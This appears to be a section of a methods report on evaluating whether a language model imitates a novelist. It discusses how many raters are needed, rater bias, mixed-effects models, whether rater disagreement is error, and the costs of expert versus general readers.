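The single-rater reliability $\rho$ of a new panel is unknown in advance, so a pilot is worthwhile. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, ran its full rating procedure on 30 drawings to estimate $\rho$, then used the low end of the estimated range to calculate that it needed 12 ratings per drawing.

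A study needs thirty-six readers per passage only if it will draw conclusions about individual passages. If the association only wants to know how the model compares with human imitators on average, the same money is better spent on more passages. Steen and Markert found low agreement about single summaries, but when they split their data into halves with different raters and different articles, the average scores of the five sources of summaries correlated at 0.91 to 0.98 between the halves. For a fixed number of judgments, giving each rater their own articles was always at least as good as having several people judge the same ones. More passages from the model cost almost nothing, so the price of human imitations will limit the number of passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid $75 for each imitation.

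Other research recommends more raters per item, mostly because its aim is different. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated studies that test which of two models better predicts people's ratings. With one measure of prediction error, the test needed at least 25 raters per item even with 1,000 items, because it depends on knowing what people think of every item. With a measure that counts how many items each model wins, adding items helped more than adding raters.

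### What averaging can't fix

The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that all raters like smooth, conventional prose and so rate the model's passages half a point too close to the novelist. Each rater also has an individual error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Raters | Error the study would report | Typical real error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
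| 36 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The reported error is $1.5/\sqrt{k}$, which shrinks towards zero. The real one is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.5^2/k}$, which never falls below 0.5.

Comparing a model's passages with human imitations removes a rater bias only if the bias affects both equally. If readers give extra points to any scene set by the sea, and the human imitators wrote about the same scene, the comparison is still fair. But if readers prefer smooth prose and the model's prose is smoother than the humans', the comparison favors the model.

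The novelists' unpublished pages help here because the researcher knows who wrote them. If most readers, when asked which passage a novelist wrote, consistently pick the model's over hers, they share a mistaken idea of her style, and adding more readers won't correct it. Known authorship is a firmer standard than the court decisions that Yuan and colleagues used for songs. But any one page may be untypical of her, so the researcher should use several.

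Averaging scores from a panel of model judges can also improve reliability less than the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used five judges and treated the predicted reliability as an upper bound, because averaging doesn't remove the differences between model families.

### Where disagreement comes from

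When two readers score a passage differently, one of them may be harsher in general, or may see something in that passage that the other doesn't, or may just be tired. A mixed model is a regression that estimates these sources separately. If reader $r$ scores passage $i$, then

$$y_{ri} = \mu + \beta m_i + u_r + v_i + w_{ri} + \varepsilon_{ri}$$

- $\mu$ is the average score for human imitations, and $\beta$ is the difference for the model's passages ($m_i$ is 1 for the model and 0 for a human).
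- $u_r$ is how generous the reader is overall.
- $v_i$ is how close the passage seems to readers in general.
- $w_{ri}$ is this reader's particular response to this passage.
- $\varepsilon_{ri}$ is whatever would change if she read it again next week.

Choices between two passages need a logistic version, which predicts the odds that a reader picks the model's passage. In either case, only repeated ratings can separate $w$ from $\varepsilon$, so the researcher should show each reader a few pairs twice. Some repeated ratings will probably differ. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, workers who rated the same term twice gave a different score 37% of the time.

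Suppose the variance in ratings is 0.5 from raters, 0.4 from passages, 0.6 from the interaction between rater and passage, and 0.5 from momentary noise. Passages account for 0.4 of a total of 2.0, so a single rater's reliability is 0.20, and the study must average 16 raters per passage to reach 0.8. If the same raters judge every passage, their generosity affects all passages equally and drops out of the comparison. A single rater's reliability then rises to $0.4/1.5 = 0.27$, and 11 raters are enough. Clearer instructions and shorter sessions might reduce the momentary noise, but they won't remove the interaction variance of 0.6 if raters really do respond differently to the same passage.

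Ignoring these sources of variation can produce false positives. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good. When the same three people judged 100 documents each, a standard significance test found a difference in about 40% of the studies, when it should have done so in 5%, because it counted a few readers' preferences as hundreds of independent opinions. Steen and Markert recommend a model in which readers can differ in which system they prefer as well as in how generous they are, which means that $\beta$ varies from reader to reader.

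Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found the same kind of error in resampled data from 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, one comparison had a p-value of 0.019 when they ignored which rater gave each rating, and 0.045 when they took this into account. Before running a study, the researcher can also use a mixed model to simulate studies of different sizes and see how often each would detect a difference large enough to matter. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) does this using variances from earlier rating studies.

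### Is disagreement a mistake?

The mixed model measures how a particular reader responds to a particular passage, but it doesn't determine whether that response should count as an error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests placing each task on a spectrum. At one end, disagreement is noise from inattention or unclear guidelines, and fixing the task should remove it. At the other end, people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, and their disagreement is worth recording.

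The best evidence that disagreement between raters is partly error comes from raters who disagree with their own earlier scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and on a subset of 250 texts their scores were almost uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated. When two of them scored the subset again, their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores (0.58 and 0.42), so much of the original disagreement can't have been a stable difference of opinion. However, the subset seems to include many texts picked because the first scores were far apart, so some improvement was likely anyway.

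Other evidence suggests that disagreement between raters is not only error. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's finding that disagreement about whether one sentence follows from another persisted as they collected more ratings, and that noise alone couldn't explain it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that in two datasets where people chose between chatbot answers, raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) discusses the movement that treats such disagreement as a source of information, and the assumptions it still has to address.

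Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, shows how misleading an average can be. Most of the 553 people who rated artworks shared a preference between abstract and figurative art, but 28% had the opposite preference. Preferences varied continuously across the midpoint, without forming separate groups. Higashi found no such reversal for faces. The minority was much smaller when a different group judged the same artworks, so the result depended on who was in the panel. The differences also didn't follow participants' reported demographics. Likewise, in *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024), readers' age, education and language had no significant effect on their ratings.

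Those studies measured which artworks people like, which is a different judgment from recognising a novelist's manner. For the association's study, the right treatment of disagreement probably depends on what raters are judging. Whether a passage shares 60 consecutive words with a book has one answer, and a rater who misses it is wrong. Whether a borrowed scene is too close has no settled answer, but raters who look at the same list of shared events should mostly agree. Style is in between, because a reader can misjudge it through inattention or reasonably care more about rhythm than about irony.

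If readers judge repeated pairs consistently but differ from each other, they may represent several audiences. Otherwise, the researcher should average their ratings. The researcher can also check for errors as in *VariErr NLI* (2024), where people explain their answers and later judge whether each explanation holds up. An answer counts as an error if the person who gave it rejects their own explanation. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical method for judging whether a task behaves as if it had one shared truth or individual ones.

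The study should publish the spread of scores along with the average. A passage that every reader scores 4 is a middling imitation, while one that half the readers score 1 and the other half score 7 has the same average but convinces half of them.

### Which instrument for which question?

| What the association wants to know | Instrument | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model repeat a novelist's sentences? | Overlap counts against all the books | Misses rewording |
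| Does it take her plot or characters? | Readers who see the closest scene, after a search | Depends on the search |
| Would her readers accept it as hers? | General readers who know her books | Low agreement, so it needs a large panel |
| What does it get wrong about her style? | Writers or scholars who explain their choices | May share the same training and taste |
| Did she write a disputed text? | Stylometry on long samples | Says little about what readers notice |
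| Which of 50 versions of the model deserves a closer look? | A language-model judge or style embedding | Easy to exploit, so people must recheck it |

General readers are suitable raters for the third question because they are the market, but a panel of college-educated online workers is only a rough substitute for a particular novelist's readers. The researcher should ask panelists whether they have read the novelist's books and analyse separately the responses of those who have.

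General readers cost less than experts per comparison but can cost more for the same reliability. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $10 per style comparison and general readers about $15 an hour. If a comparison takes seven minutes, a guess based on three passages and a written explanation, a general reader costs $1.75. To reach a reliability of 0.8 on prompted text, 36 general readers would cost $63 per pair and three experts $30. On fine-tuned text, 12 general readers would cost $21 and four experts $40.

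A model judge is most useful for sorting. It can compare thousands of passages and select the closest ones for human raters, provided that the raters also get a random sample of the rest, so that researchers can see what the judge missed. Researchers have to recheck the judge's agreement with human raters for each new version of the model being evaluated, especially if the developers trained against the judge's scores.

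For one novelist, the results might show that two of the model's ten passages contained runs of more than 50 words from her 2011 novel. In the five outlined scenes, readers chose the model's passage over a human imitation 62% of the time and over her own unpublished pages 38% of the time. The latter figure was 24% among people who had read her books and 46% among everyone else.
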